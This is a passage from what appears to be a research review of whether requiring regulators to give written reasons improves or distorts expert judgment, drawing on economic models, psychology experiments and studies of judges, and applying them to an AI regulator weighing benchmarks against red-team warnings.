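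His example is a workplace safety agency that wants to limit a pollutant. The agency knows how many lives the limit would save each year, but the court knows only that the number is between 0 and 20, with every number equally likely. The agency thinks the limit is worth its cost if it saves at least 12 lives, and the court only if it saves at least 18. If the agency sets the limit, the court can infer that it will save between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, which is not enough. Now suppose the agency also produces a detailed record, and would make that effort only if the limit saved at least 16 lives, four more than before. The court can then infer that the limit will save between 16 and 20 lives, or 18 on average, and it upholds the limit.

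The expense also deters the agency from issuing some rules. Critics of hard look review object to this, but Stephenson argues that it may be useful. In his example, the agency would abandon a rule that saved 14 lives, but a fully informed court would have rejected that rule anyway. An agency may also want a rule for bad reasons, such as protecting established firms from competition. Stephenson argues that the signal still works in that case, though less precisely, as long as the agency also shares some of the court's goals.

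The theory also fits an AI regulator badly. In the basic model, the agency knows the truth, but an AI regulator may be sincere and willing to spend money yet still be wrong. Courts rarely review inaction, so having to produce an elaborate explanation makes it harder to restrict an AI model but not to leave it unrestricted. The signal also depends on explanations being hard to produce. Stephenson predicted that an agency that got better at writing records would have to write more impressive ones to send the same signal. Language models have made long, polished documents easy to produce, so a court should now learn much less from one.

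### Reasons that experts cannot put into words

These benefits shrink if officials cannot write down what actually persuaded them. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* describes two ways that giving public reasons can go wrong. The first comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned in 2002 that people tend to shade the truth when they know the public will read their words. Experts make the decision they would have made anyway and invent acceptable reasons for it. Nguyen adds a worse possibility, that experts stop making decisions they cannot justify to outsiders. Their real reasons depend on training the public lacks, and they expect trouble if they cannot explain themselves, so they keep to choices anyone can understand.

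Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, its key measure was overhead, the share of donations that a charity spends on its own staff and administration. Low overhead sounds efficient, so donors rewarded it. Charities competed to cut it, and some ended up with too few staff to do their work well.

O'Neill describes sound decisions with false published reasons, while Nguyen describes worse decisions whose published reasons may be accurate. A researcher cannot tell which has happened from the published reasons alone, because they can look equally tidy in both cases. The law professor Wendy Wagner's "science charade", in which regulators present policy choices as if science had settled them, is closer to O'Neill's case.

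Gersen and Vermeule see the same pressure on agencies that have to satisfy judges. One of their examples is nuclear weapons design. After the United States stopped live tests, designers had to rely on computer models, and veterans warned that younger colleagues trusted the calculations too much. An experienced red-teamer may similarly sense that a model is close to doing something it has not yet done, and substitution displaces that kind of judgment.

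If judges accept unspoken expertise, an official with no good reason can claim it too, as Gersen and Vermeule recognise. Judges can strike down a sound decision that experts could not explain, or uphold a bad one, and Gersen and Vermeule do not claim to know which kind of review is best overall. They suggest that judges defer more to experience on questions about particular people and firms, such as whether a car executive is bluffing about costs, than on questions that statistics can answer. They also expect judges to lose patience with an agency that keeps asking for trust. These rules would not help much with a new AI regulator, because it has no reputation for judges to consider, and whether a model would help an attacker is partly a statistical question and partly a matter of experience.

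Nguyen concedes that public scrutiny exposes bias and corruption, and thinks it is most justified where officials are likely to be corrupt and the people watching them are careful. This concession matters for AI regulation because AI companies have billions of dollars at stake and a strong incentive to court their regulators. Nguyen expects other forms of transparency, such as opening the evidence to fellow experts, to reduce the harm without removing it. A red team, for example, could explain its reasoning in full to the EU's scientific panel and in outline to everyone else.

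### Effort and reputation

A duty to give reasons can also affect what evidence is available. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their time between tasks that an employer can measure and tasks that it cannot. If the employer rewards the measured tasks, workers spend less time on the others. Gersen and Vermeule cite this point when discussing the economists who review regulations for the White House. A former Environmental Protection Agency official had criticised these reviewers for concentrating on whatever was easiest to observe and count.

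Suppose a testing team has 100 hours for each model. A benchmark takes 10 hours and produces a page that the regulator's lawyers can use, while open-ended probing takes 60 hours and may produce only a hunch. If managers judge the team by how well its decisions survive in court, the team will cut the probing first. Officials may then weigh the evidence fairly, but most of it will be the kind that is easy to document and defend, because nobody had time to look for other kinds.

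Holmström and Milgrom proposed weakening the rewards for the measured task or giving the two tasks to different people. A regulator could keep its red team away from litigation and have other staff write the documents. But having one person do both tasks may also help, since a tester who keeps a careful log for the lawyers may notice patterns she would otherwise miss.

Experts' concern for their reputation can distort their advice even when explaining it takes them no time. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who wants to look able but does not know whether he is good or bad, which are equally likely. He must say whether the world is in state 1 or state 0, which are also equally likely. A bad expert's private information is no better than a coin toss. A good expert always recognises state 1 but is also guessing when the state is 0.

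If the employer sees only whether the expert turned out to be right, the expert does best by saying what he believes, and he is right five times in eight. If the employer also sees what he said, he no longer does best by being honest. Saying 0 when the truth is 1 reveals that he is a bad expert, because a good one would have known, whereas wrongly saying 1 reveals nothing about his ability. So the expert always says 1, whatever he believes. He is then right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about his ability.

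A company will know if a regulator has blocked its model, so Prat's result applies mainly to the advice behind the decision. If people think the best testers are those who spot hidden dangers, publishing each tester's recommendation would give testers a reason to call every model dangerous, and their warnings would carry little information. If the field instead admired people for seeing through hype, testers might call every model safe.

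In Prat's model, experts conform only when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good experts in the example recognised state 0 at least three times in four, they could give honest advice even if it were published. Experts also have less reason to conform when they risk being proved wrong, so Prat concludes that governments should not reveal advice before people can see the results of the decision. Sweden, for instance, releases working papers only after it has implemented a decision. For an AI regulator, a delay would make sense only for models it allows to be released, because only their effects will become visible. Economists can test the theory on real experts at central banks that publish transcripts of their meetings.

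### When no reason favours either choice

In all these accounts the official has a real reason, even if it is awkward to state. Gersen and Vermeule argue that sometimes an official has no reason to choose one answer over another. The US Secretary of the Interior once had to decide whether a species of lizard was threatened when nobhad reliable population figures. The Secretary had a good reason to decide, because the law required it, but no good reason to choose either answer, because the evidence supported neither. A court that insists on a reason for the choice will either overturn every answer or teach the agency to invent a reason.

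Gersen and Vermeule argue that when officials have no sound basis for putting a probability on harm, planning for the worst case and planning for the best case are equally rational, so a court should leave the choice to the officials. They think such cases are common where the science is new, though they offer this as an impression, not a finding.

Even so, an agency in that position can meet the demand in *State Farm* to set out its evidence and say why it did not wait for more. It can also explain why it leaned towards or away from caution. Gersen and Vermeule's own discussion of mistakes supplies one such reason. If officials list a species that did not need protection, they waste money and can correct the error later, but if they fail to list one that did, it may die out. An AI regulator could likewise justify caution in one sentence by explaining that it can later reverse a decision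 to block a model but cannot recall a model that users have already downloaded.

### A worked example

If the regulator can put rough probabilities on the danger, one can calculate when a duty to give reasons would help. In an invented example, one model in five is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes 5 units of harm, and blocking a safe one causes 1. A public test flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. The regulator's experts flag 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent of the test's.

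Among the models that pass the test but worry the experts, the dangerous ones make up 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072 of all models, so releasing this group would give an expected loss of 5 × 0.072 = 0.36. The safe ones make up 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 of all models, so blocking the group would give an expected loss of 0.128. Blocking therefore has the smaller expected loss. The following table gives the results of the same calculation for each combination of results from the test and the experts.

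| Public test | Experts | Cost of releasing | Cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flag | 0.54 | 0.032 | Block |
| Flags | Do not flag | 0.06 | 0.128 | Release |
| Does not flag | Flag | 0.36 | 0.128 | Block |
| Does not flag | Do not flag | 0.04 | 0.512 | Release |

A regulator that always makes the choice with the lower expected loss loses 0.26 per model on average. In every row, the experts favour that choice, so the test never changes the decision. A regulator that relies only on the test, blocking the models it flags and releasing the rest, loses 0.56. One that ignores the evidence and releases every model loses 1.0.

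Suppose the duty to give reasons now allows officials to rely only on the test. If, without the duty, they would ignore the evidence and release the model in a share *q* of decisions and use all the evidence in the rest, the loss would be 0.26 + 0.74*q*. With the duty, the loss is 0.56, so the duty helps only if *q* is more than about 41%. A duty that also lets officials state and weigh expert judgment keeps the loss at 0.26, which is never worse than having no duty.

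The result depends above all on the experts being better than the test. If they flagged only 60% of dangerous models, as the test does, they would still be useful as a second opinion, but the loss from using both would be 0.45, and the test-only duty would be better once *q* passed about 20%. If officials believed that their experts caught 90% when they actually caught 40%, the loss from following them would be 0.76, and officials would do better with the test alone even if none of them were careless. A regulator may not know how accurate its experts are, because once it blocks a model it cannot find out whether they were right about it.

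The 41% also depends on careless officials releasing everything. If they blocked everything instead, the loss would be 0.8 and the figure would rise to about 56%. The stakes matter even more. If releasing a dangerous model caused a loss of 50 instead of 5, passing the test would not justify release. A regulator that could use only the test would block every model and lose 0.8, compared with 0.69 if it used all the evidence. But a careless release would lose 10 on average, so the test-only duty, though badly designed, would be worth having if officials were careless in just over 1% of decisions.

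Officials may also care more about being proved right than about limiting losses. Among the models that pass the test but worry the experts, 36% are dangerous. An official who wants to be right will release them, because each is probably safe. But if releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 5 and blocking a safe one causes a loss of 1, blocking is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in six. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that this problem can undermine Prat's remedy of letting people see the results. Experts who expect this scrutiny may pick the answer most likely to be correct, which can do harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

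The figure of 0.26 for the more open duty rests on the assumption that expert judgment loses nothing when officials write it down. Nguyen, and Gersen and Vermeule, would doubt that. If the written version caught only 75% of dangerous models, the loss would be 0.39, still well below the 0.56 from the test alone. But the open duty would then be worthwhile only if officials would otherwise ignore the evidence in more than about 17% of decisions.

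## Laboratory experiments on justification and accuracy

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether having to give reasons improves or distorts people's judgments, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify a judgment and assuring others that they will not. Most participants were students, and their tasks ranged from estimating a stranger's grades to predicting whether North Korea would test a long-range missile.

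Some of these questions had a correct answer. Others, such as which of two beers to buy, did not, so the researchers tested whether people chose consistently, for example whether adding an irrelevant third beer changed their choices. These tests of consistency are weaker evidence about accuracy, because an inconsistent choice can still be a good one.

### When expecting to explain helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that only a few kinds of accountability make people think harder and more critically. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgment. People who know the audience's views can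 simply agree with them, and people who have already taken a position tend to defend it.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these ideas by asking 325 students about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some students expected to discuss their answers with a liberal, some with a conservative, and some with a person whose politics they did not know. The rest were promised confidentiality. Students who knew their partner's politics shifted their views towards their partner's. Those who did not know wrote more complex thoughts that weighed both sides, but only if they wrote them before taking a position. Students who took a position first mostly wrote justifications for it. The experiment measured how open-mindedly the students thought, but could not show whether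 their views were right.

Better evidence on accuracy comes from a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Jae Il Kim, in which students predicted how other people had answered a personality test. Students who expected to explain their predictions made more accurate ones and had more realistic confidence in them. But Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability does not correct mistakes that come only from not knowing a formal rule. An official who does not know how to combine a test result with the share of models that are dangerous will not learn how by writing an explanation. A later review by Hall (2015) also lists harms of accountability, including more age stereotyping and wasted resources. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

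An AI regulator would meet some of the conditions. Its officials would know from the start that they had to give reasons, and judges would ask how they reached the decision. But officials often know what their minister wants, and in EU cases that may end in a fine, the Commission drafts its findings before the company replies.

### Using more of the evidence, good and bad

In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared process accountability, in which people expect to answer for how they made their judgments, with outcome accountability, in which they expect to answer for how accurate the judgments were. Participants judged other people's attitudes from information about them. Process accountability made participants use more of the information, which helped only when the information was relevant. In one experiment it improved calibration, meaning that people's stated probabilities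 more closely matched how often they were right. In the other it improved their ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Neither experiment showed a gain in overall accuracy. Outcome accountability mainly made judgments noisier.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found a clearer case of harm. They asked 160 students to predict the grades of Robert, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read facts that students in a pretest had rated as worthless for predicting grades, such as that Robert played tennis a few times a month. Others read further relevant facts that either supported or contradicted the first. Half the participants expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, which the researchers gave as the average grade.

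| Evidence about Robert | No explanation expected | Explanation expected |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and contradicting facts | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Irrelevant facts weakened everyone's predictions, but people who expected to explain themselves almost gave theirs up. Their notes help explain why. One student decided that Robert was emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for more than two months, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial. A second task, judging whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, gave a similar result. On an 11-point scale, irrelevant facts moved estimates from 2.35 to 1.45 points from the midpoint among people who did not expect to explain themselves, and from 2.55 to 0.45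 among those who did.

This differs from substitution. The students gave weight to tennis because they were trying to use all the information they had, and nothing suggests that they found tennis easy to defend. They also responded more strongly to facts that mattered. But the effect on a regulator could look similar. If a red team's clear warning arrived in a file with 40 pages of inconclusive test results, officials who expected to account for the whole file might give the warning less weight because of those results.

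Each figure in the table is based on only about 20 students, and Robert had no real grades to check the predictions against. Participants may also have assumed that nobody would mention tennis unless it mattered. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger reported in 1996 that the effect depended partly on whether people expected everything in the file to be relevant. A regulator might therefore reduce the effect by telling officials that much of a file may be useless.

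*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people who had to account for how they made their judgments did better than people who had to account for the results. The advantage appeared only on relatively simple tasks where each clue contributed separately, not on tasks where the clues interacted. The clues to an AI model's risk interact, because a dangerous skill matters much less if few people can use the model and its safeguards work.

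### Choosing what is easy to defend

The experiments closest to substitution come from research on shopping. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose between products such as a $1.90 six-pack of beer rated 65 for quality and a $2.80 six-pack rated 75. Some also saw a $3.10 six-pack, also rated 75. Nobody has a reason to buy it when the same quality costs $2.80, but adding it made the $2.80 beer more popular, which psychologists call the decoy effect.

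Simonson promised some students that their choices would be confidential. He told the others that a booklet would list their choices by name and that the class might ask them to justify their choices. Among students who expected to justify their choices, 87% chose the $2.80 beer when a decoy favoured it and 53% when a decoy favoured its rival. In the confidential group, the shares were 67% and 57%. Across the beers and a similar set of cars, the decoy's effect was about 17 percentage points larger for students who expected to justify their choices.

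Simonson argued that these students did not know whether their classmates cared more about price or quality. Any classmate would accept that one beer was plainly better than another, so students could safely give that as a reason, even though it was irrelevant to the real choice. A separate group of 100 students predicted that choices supported by this reason would be easier to justify and attract less criticism. Lerner and Tetlock list an audience with unknown views among their conditions for better thinking, but here it led people to a poor argument that everyone would accept.

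Results were less consistent for another kind of safe choice, the middle option in a range. Simonson expected people who had to justify their choices to favour it, and they did in a pilot with 147 students. In the main study the difference was only 2.6 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance. The effect was significant at his own university, where students took the threat of having to justify their choices more seriously.

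In 2013, researchers tested the decoy effect again with 242 business students, who chose either a job for themselves or a plant manager for a company. In the control group, 68% chose the option that the decoy favoured. Among students told to expect to write and perhaps discuss an explanation, 76% did, but the difference could be due to chance. Having to explain therefore did not clearly strengthen the decoy effect, but it did not remove it either. Only about half of this group said they had expected to explain themselves, so the experiment may have understated the effect of having to explain.

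The same researchers reminded a third group that they might regret their choice. Only 41% of this group chose the favoured option, and the decoy effect disappeared. These students reported thinking more about justifying the choice to themselves, while the students facing an outside reader reported thinking more about justifying it to others. Across all groups, 53 students wrote that the favoured option beat the decoy, and 52 of them had chosen it. But the students wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have thought of this argument only when they had to explain their choice.

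*Do the Right Thing* (1999) studied advertising professionals, who, unlike students choosing beer, had expertise to set aside. They rated 12 advertisements, received research data on them, and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. Having to justify their predictions led staff in the research and account departments, whose supervisors favoured numbers, to give the data more weight. It led creative staff, whose supervisors valued empathy and personal judgment, to give the data less weight. When the data were a poor guide, professionals who had to justify their predictions relied more on their own judgment.

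The last finding is evidence against a simple version of substitution, because having to justify a prediction made these people notice that the numbers were weak. The difference between departments suggests that people lean towards the evidence their own audience respects. A regulator run by lawyers might therefore come to favour scores, while one run by former red-teamers might rely too much on impressions. Having to justify their predictions also made the professionals more confident, whether or not those predictions were accurate.

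### When reasons are hard to put into words

Writing down reasons can change a judgment even if nobody will assess the reasons. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked about 50 students to taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The average correlation with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.55 for students who only rated the jams and 0.11 for those who first listed why they liked or disliked each one. The researchers thought that people focused on reasons that came easily to mind and then changed their preferences to fit. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses made choices that matched expert opinion less well.

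This substitution happened without a judge or a critic, and it fits Nguyen's worry that experts who must explain themselves to outsiders start making different decisions. But the jam tasters were novices, and Wilson and other colleagues had found two years earlier that analysing reasons disrupted people's attitudes less when they knew the subject well. An experienced red-teamer may therefore be less affected than the students were.

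Later tests suggest that the effect occurs in some settings and depends on the task. Joyce McMackin and Paul Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements but better at estimating the length of the Amazon. Dozens of laboratories then repeated a related experiment of Schooler's, in which describing a robber's face had made witnesses 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. In the repeat experiments, the drop compared with witnesses who wrote no description was 4 points for those who wrote one straight after seeing the robber and 16 points for those who wrote it 20 minutes later, just before the line-up.

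Psychologists in Berlin and Basel ran two experiments designed to detect whether having to justify judgments makes them less accurate, and found no such effect. In Berlin, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The effects of the four features multiplied together, so people did best by remembering similar bugs. Everyone made 250 practice judgments and was told the right answer after each one. After 20 randomly chosen judgments, some people had to explain their judgment well enough for a stranger to reproduce it, and could win a voucher if the stranger came close. In Basel, 110 people did a version in which the effects of the features added up, which should have suited careful explanation.

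Explaining their judgments did not make the first group less accurate or the second more accurate. In Berlin, the results were about five times as likely if justification made no difference to accuracy as if it did. In Basel, they were about 11 times as likely if justification did not improve accuracy on new bugs as if it did. People who explained their judgments did not change how they judged, and those who wrote better explanations were no more accurate. The only clear change was that people were slightly less confident just after explaining a judgment.

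Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident. *The Role of Actively Openminded Thinking in Information Acquisition, Accuracy and Calibration* reports a similar result from earlier experiments in which people wrote arguments against their own estimates. Their confidence fell while their accuracy stayed about the same, which narrowed the gap between the two. An official who became less sure might order more tests, or might settle on a score because it felt safer.

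The bug experiments are good evidence that occasional explanation does little when people get constant feedback. They are weaker evidence about a regulator, whose officials would explain every important decision and seldom learn whether they were right.

### Forecasters judged on their explanations

A forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency resembled a regulator's work more closely. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 people, most of them highly educated, who predicted events such as whether Ebola would reach an EU country. They could answer up to 137 questions over ten months and revise their forecasts as news came in. All took the same training, and the researchers then judged some on accuracy, some on their reasoning, and some on both.

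The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a forecast, so lower is better. In their version, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst, and answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. They averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.277, the group judged on both 0.297, and the group judged on reasoning 0.330. The gap between the accuracy and reasoning groups was small, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, but it grew over time.

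All of the forecasters could write explanations, so the experiment tested the effect of judging them on those explanations. Half of the reasoning score came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful each explanation was. The other half came from counts, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included, which the researchers chose because they had correlated with accuracy in earlier years. Forecasters did not know the exact formula, so they could not easily tailor their work to it, but the result is still a reason to be wary of judging officials by signs of diligence.

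Forecasters made better predictions after reading explanations written by others who were judged on their reasoning. This suggests that a regulator's published reasons could improve later decisions by other authorities, even if writing them did little to improve the original decision.

The tournament provides weaker evidence on whether judging people on their reasoning is better than not judging them at all. A group that faced no accountability did much worse, at 0.411, but the researchers recruited it separately, with fewer entry requirements, and gave it no training or feedback. Lack of training probably explains little of the gap, because an untrained group judged on accuracy scored 0.269. Differences between the recruits may explain more.

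### Rare harms and little feedback

An AI regulator can rarely judge its officials on accuracy for severe harms, even though the tournament makes this look attractive. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the difficulties of judging intelligence analysts this way. A good warning can look wrong because someone acted on it and prevented the harm. An analyst who overestimated an enemy can reply that underestimating it would have been a worse mistake. Managers can also raise their accuracy scores by predicting more easy things. Tetlock and Mellers still thought that rough measures of accuracy were worth exploring alongside checks on reasoning. A regulator could score its staff on smaller predictions that resolve quickly, such as whether outsiders will break a model's safeguards within a month.

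Feedback also affects how much a duty to explain might harm expert judgment. Intuition tends to be reliable when a field has stable patterns and the expert has had a chance to learn them. Red-teamers find out within minutes whether an attempt to get round a safeguard has worked, so their sense that a safeguard is close to failing may be worth protecting even if they cannot explain it. They get almost no feedback on whether criminals will use a model to cause a disaster, so requiring them to explain that judgment risks less, because there is less reason to trust the intuition behind it.

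Rare risks also lack reliable probabilities. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people avoid options with unknown odds. An official with this tendency might prefer a benchmark with a known error rate to a red team's concern without one, even if the concern is the better guide. None of these experiments tested that choice with a catastrophic risk, so this part of the substitution hypothesis has the least direct evidence.

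Laboratory studies may also make process accountability look better than it would be in an established agency. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) points out that participants usually do not know what their evaluators consider good reasoning, so they prepare for any objection. People in real organisations learn which procedures their superiors approve of and can simply follow them. Patil and colleagues add that participants judged on process often expected an interview, which may have made them feel respected, while those judged on results often expected only a bonus. A new AI regulator would be more like the laboratory, because nobody yet knows which explanations of an evaluation a court will accept. After several rulings, officials would know which explanations courts accept and would have less reason to think beyond them.

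## Experiments with judges and officials who must write reasons

Judges write reasons as part of their job and already know which explanations a higher court will accept, so experiments with them are a better guide to how an established regulator would behave than experiments with students. Researchers usually give the judges a case, change one detail for some of them and compare the rulings. Most of these cases have no agreed right answer, so researchers learn little about accuracy. The experiments mainly test fidelity, because the changed detail is usually something judges must ignore by law.

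Experiments with real judges can produce different results from experiments with law students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools decided the same case. Sympathy for one side swayed the judges but the law did not, while the students showed the opposite pattern. A handbook chapter, *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), concludes that results plausibly carry over to real courts only when the experiments are fairly realistic, above all in using real judges. By the same logic, findings about judges may not carry over fully to officials who regulate AI, who would spend more time on test results than on legal argument.

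### Writing reasons before deciding

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested whether writing reasons keeps judges from punishing a defendant more harshly because they dislike her. He gave 145 serving judges in China's Zhejiang Province a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She drove after them to get her wallet back and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or committed manslaughter, and what sentence she deserved.

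Some of them also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which a separate trial would deal with. Some judges ruled straight away, some had to write their reasons first, and the rest had to wait one minute before ruling. The table shows the average sentence in years.

| Procedure | Bribe not mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule straight away | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
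| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Among judges who ruled straight away, the bribe nearly tripled the sentence. Writing reasons first reduced this gap by about three quarters. But each group had only about 25 judges, and although the original gap was clearly more than chance, the reduction was significant only at the 10% level.

The one-minute wait worked about as well as writing reasons, and the published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), reports the same pattern. Much of the benefit may therefore come from slowing down, in which case an AI regulator could get some of it from a compulsory pause without publishing anything. But the gap in conviction rates was 15 percentage points among judges who ruled immediately, 14 among those who waited, and almost zero among those who wrote reasons, which suggests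 that writing itself matters. The groups were too small to show which pattern is real.

Liu also tested whether writing reasons made judges ignore legally relevant facts. In another case, a poor man stole 23,172 yuan from his co-workers after his wages were three months late. Some judges read that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which under Chinese law justifies a longer sentence. Reading this added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote reasons first. So writing reasons reduced the influence of a fact that the law excluded without reducing the influence of the earlier theft.

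This is mildly reassuring about substitution, but an earlier conviction is very easy to write down. Liu did not test a relevant fact that was hard to put into words, as a red team's unease would be.

### What the written reasons leave out

Readers of a judge's opinion usually cannot tell whether dislike of a party influenced the ruling. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how Chinese judges justify improperly influenced rulings. In one experiment, which Katz describes in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, a landlord had delayed a tenant's move-in date. Judges awarded the tenant more when the case materials presented the landlord as having poor moral character.

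Judges rarely admit to an influence like this. Liu and Li found that the judges interpreted vague standards to suit the result, changed which law they applied, found or denied that one event had caused another, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

Both findings can be true, partly because the studies measured different things. Liu compared the average rulings of judges who did and did not write reasons first, and found that writing reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Liu and Li looked at how judges argue for a biased result, and a judge who remains biased after writing reasons can still produce a competent opinion.

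The timing of the writing probably matters too. American judges say a ruling "won't write" when they try to set out the argument for it and find that they can't. That can change the outcome only if the judge is still willing to change her mind. A judge who has already settled on a result can use her legal skill to defend it.

Risk assessments give officials many ways to justify a decision they already favour. An official who wanted to release a model could choose a favourable benchmark, assume that few people would misuse the model, or argue that it gives attackers nothing they don't already have. Each choice might look reasonable in print. An official who wanted to punish a company could make the opposite choices.

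The effect may be worse if one person decides and another writes. In the third of Liu's published studies, judges delegated the reason writing, much as American judges let their clerks draft opinions, and this reinforced their biases. In agencies, too, senior officials often decide and lawyers draft the reasons. Liu and Li (2024) expected a similar problem when a judge decides, an AI system drafts the reasons and the judge revises them, because the draft would confirm what the judge already thought. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. A regulator that used a language model to write up its decisions might face the same problem.

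Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, found a wide gap between what influenced judges' decisions and the reasons they gave. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a realistic appeal from an international criminal tribunal, varying a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the personal facts. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by about 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the personal facts.

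Judges also leave legitimate influences out of their written reasons. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave 48 Chinese judges up to an hour to decide a similar appeal, each with one of three precedents. Of the judges given the precedent that strongly favoured the defendant, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those given the other two. The judges spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statutes, and 68% read the precedent first, yet only 29% mentioned it in their reasons.

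This is probably because China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite ordinary earlier decisions as the basis for a ruling. The judges appear to have used a sensible source and then written the kind of opinion the rules allow. An AI regulator could be in the same position if its best evidence were classified or came from testers whose impressions its lawyers did not want to defend. This problem is closer to O'Neill's worry about invented reasons than to Nguyen's worry about worse decisions. It also limits what anyone can learn from published decisions on AI models, because a decision that cites only a benchmark may have rested on much more evidence.

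### A pull towards the formal rule

In a second experiment, Liu gave judges a case where the legal rule led to one answer and fairness to another. A poor man was taking his wife to hospital by motorcycle after her waters had broken when he hit a pedestrian, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required the driver to pay for the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. All the judges wrote reasons, some before ruling and others afterwards.

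Twenty-four of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons before ruling ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who ruled first. The average award was 183,490 yuan among judges who wrote first and 138,402 yuan among those who ruled first. Judges who ruled first were also more confident in their rulings (69% compared with 56%), which Liu takes as a sign that they were persuading themselves. Under the EU's urgent procedure, officials would likewise hear the company's objections only after committing to a decision.

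*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on this kind of conflict. According to Katz's research summary, *Judicial Decision Making*, judges who had to justify their decisions in writing followed the formal legal rule more closely and relied less on their sense of fairness.

This is the closest experimental analogue of substitution. A formal rule is easy to cite, while an appeal to fairness invites objections, so the rule is easier to defend in writing. When judges had to write reasons, they gave more weight to the rule and less to fairness. Regulators might similarly give more weight to a test score and less to a red team's warning.

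The analogy fails in three ways. A legal rule binds a judge, so a judge who gives it more weight may be doing her job, whereas a test score has no such authority and matters only for the information it carries about a model's danger. The experiments with hard cases also offer no independent measure of how much weight the rule deserved. Finally, the fairness argument in the motorcycle case is easy to state. The driver was poor and his wife was in labour. A judge hesitates because she is unsure whether the law lets her use those facts, while a tester may be unable to explain her concern.

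The analogy is closer where the law contains a number, such as the AI Act's threshold for training computation. Officials who had to explain departing from that number would be in much the same position as the judges. If a statute instead required officials to consider the views of expert testers, the same pull towards the law might keep them from neglecting those views.

Katz's other experiments show why a pull towards legible material can be useful. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, 300 members of the public and 339 legal practitioners interpreted ambiguous rules. One question was whether leaving out containers of drinking water, meant either for hikers or for drug smugglers, counted as littering. Participants told to follow the plain meaning of the text were less swayed by sympathy than those told to consider the lawmakers' intentions or good policy. The practitioners showed bias in two of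 the four cases, even when their written reasons did not mention the fact that caused it.

A regulator's officials may like a company because it is a national success, or resent it for lobbying against them. Sticking to a published threshold would reduce the influence of those feelings, but also of good judgment that the threshold does not capture. No experiment has yet tested both influences in the same case file to see which one a threshold reduces more.

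### Where writing reasons changed little

An experiment with Swedish judges found a much weaker result. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, sent a questionnaire to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, non-lawyers who sit alongside the professionals. It described a witness to an assault who had served two years in prison for weapons offences, and asked how far this should count against his credibility. Before answering, some judges had to give reasons why the conviction would affect his credibility and reasons why it would not.

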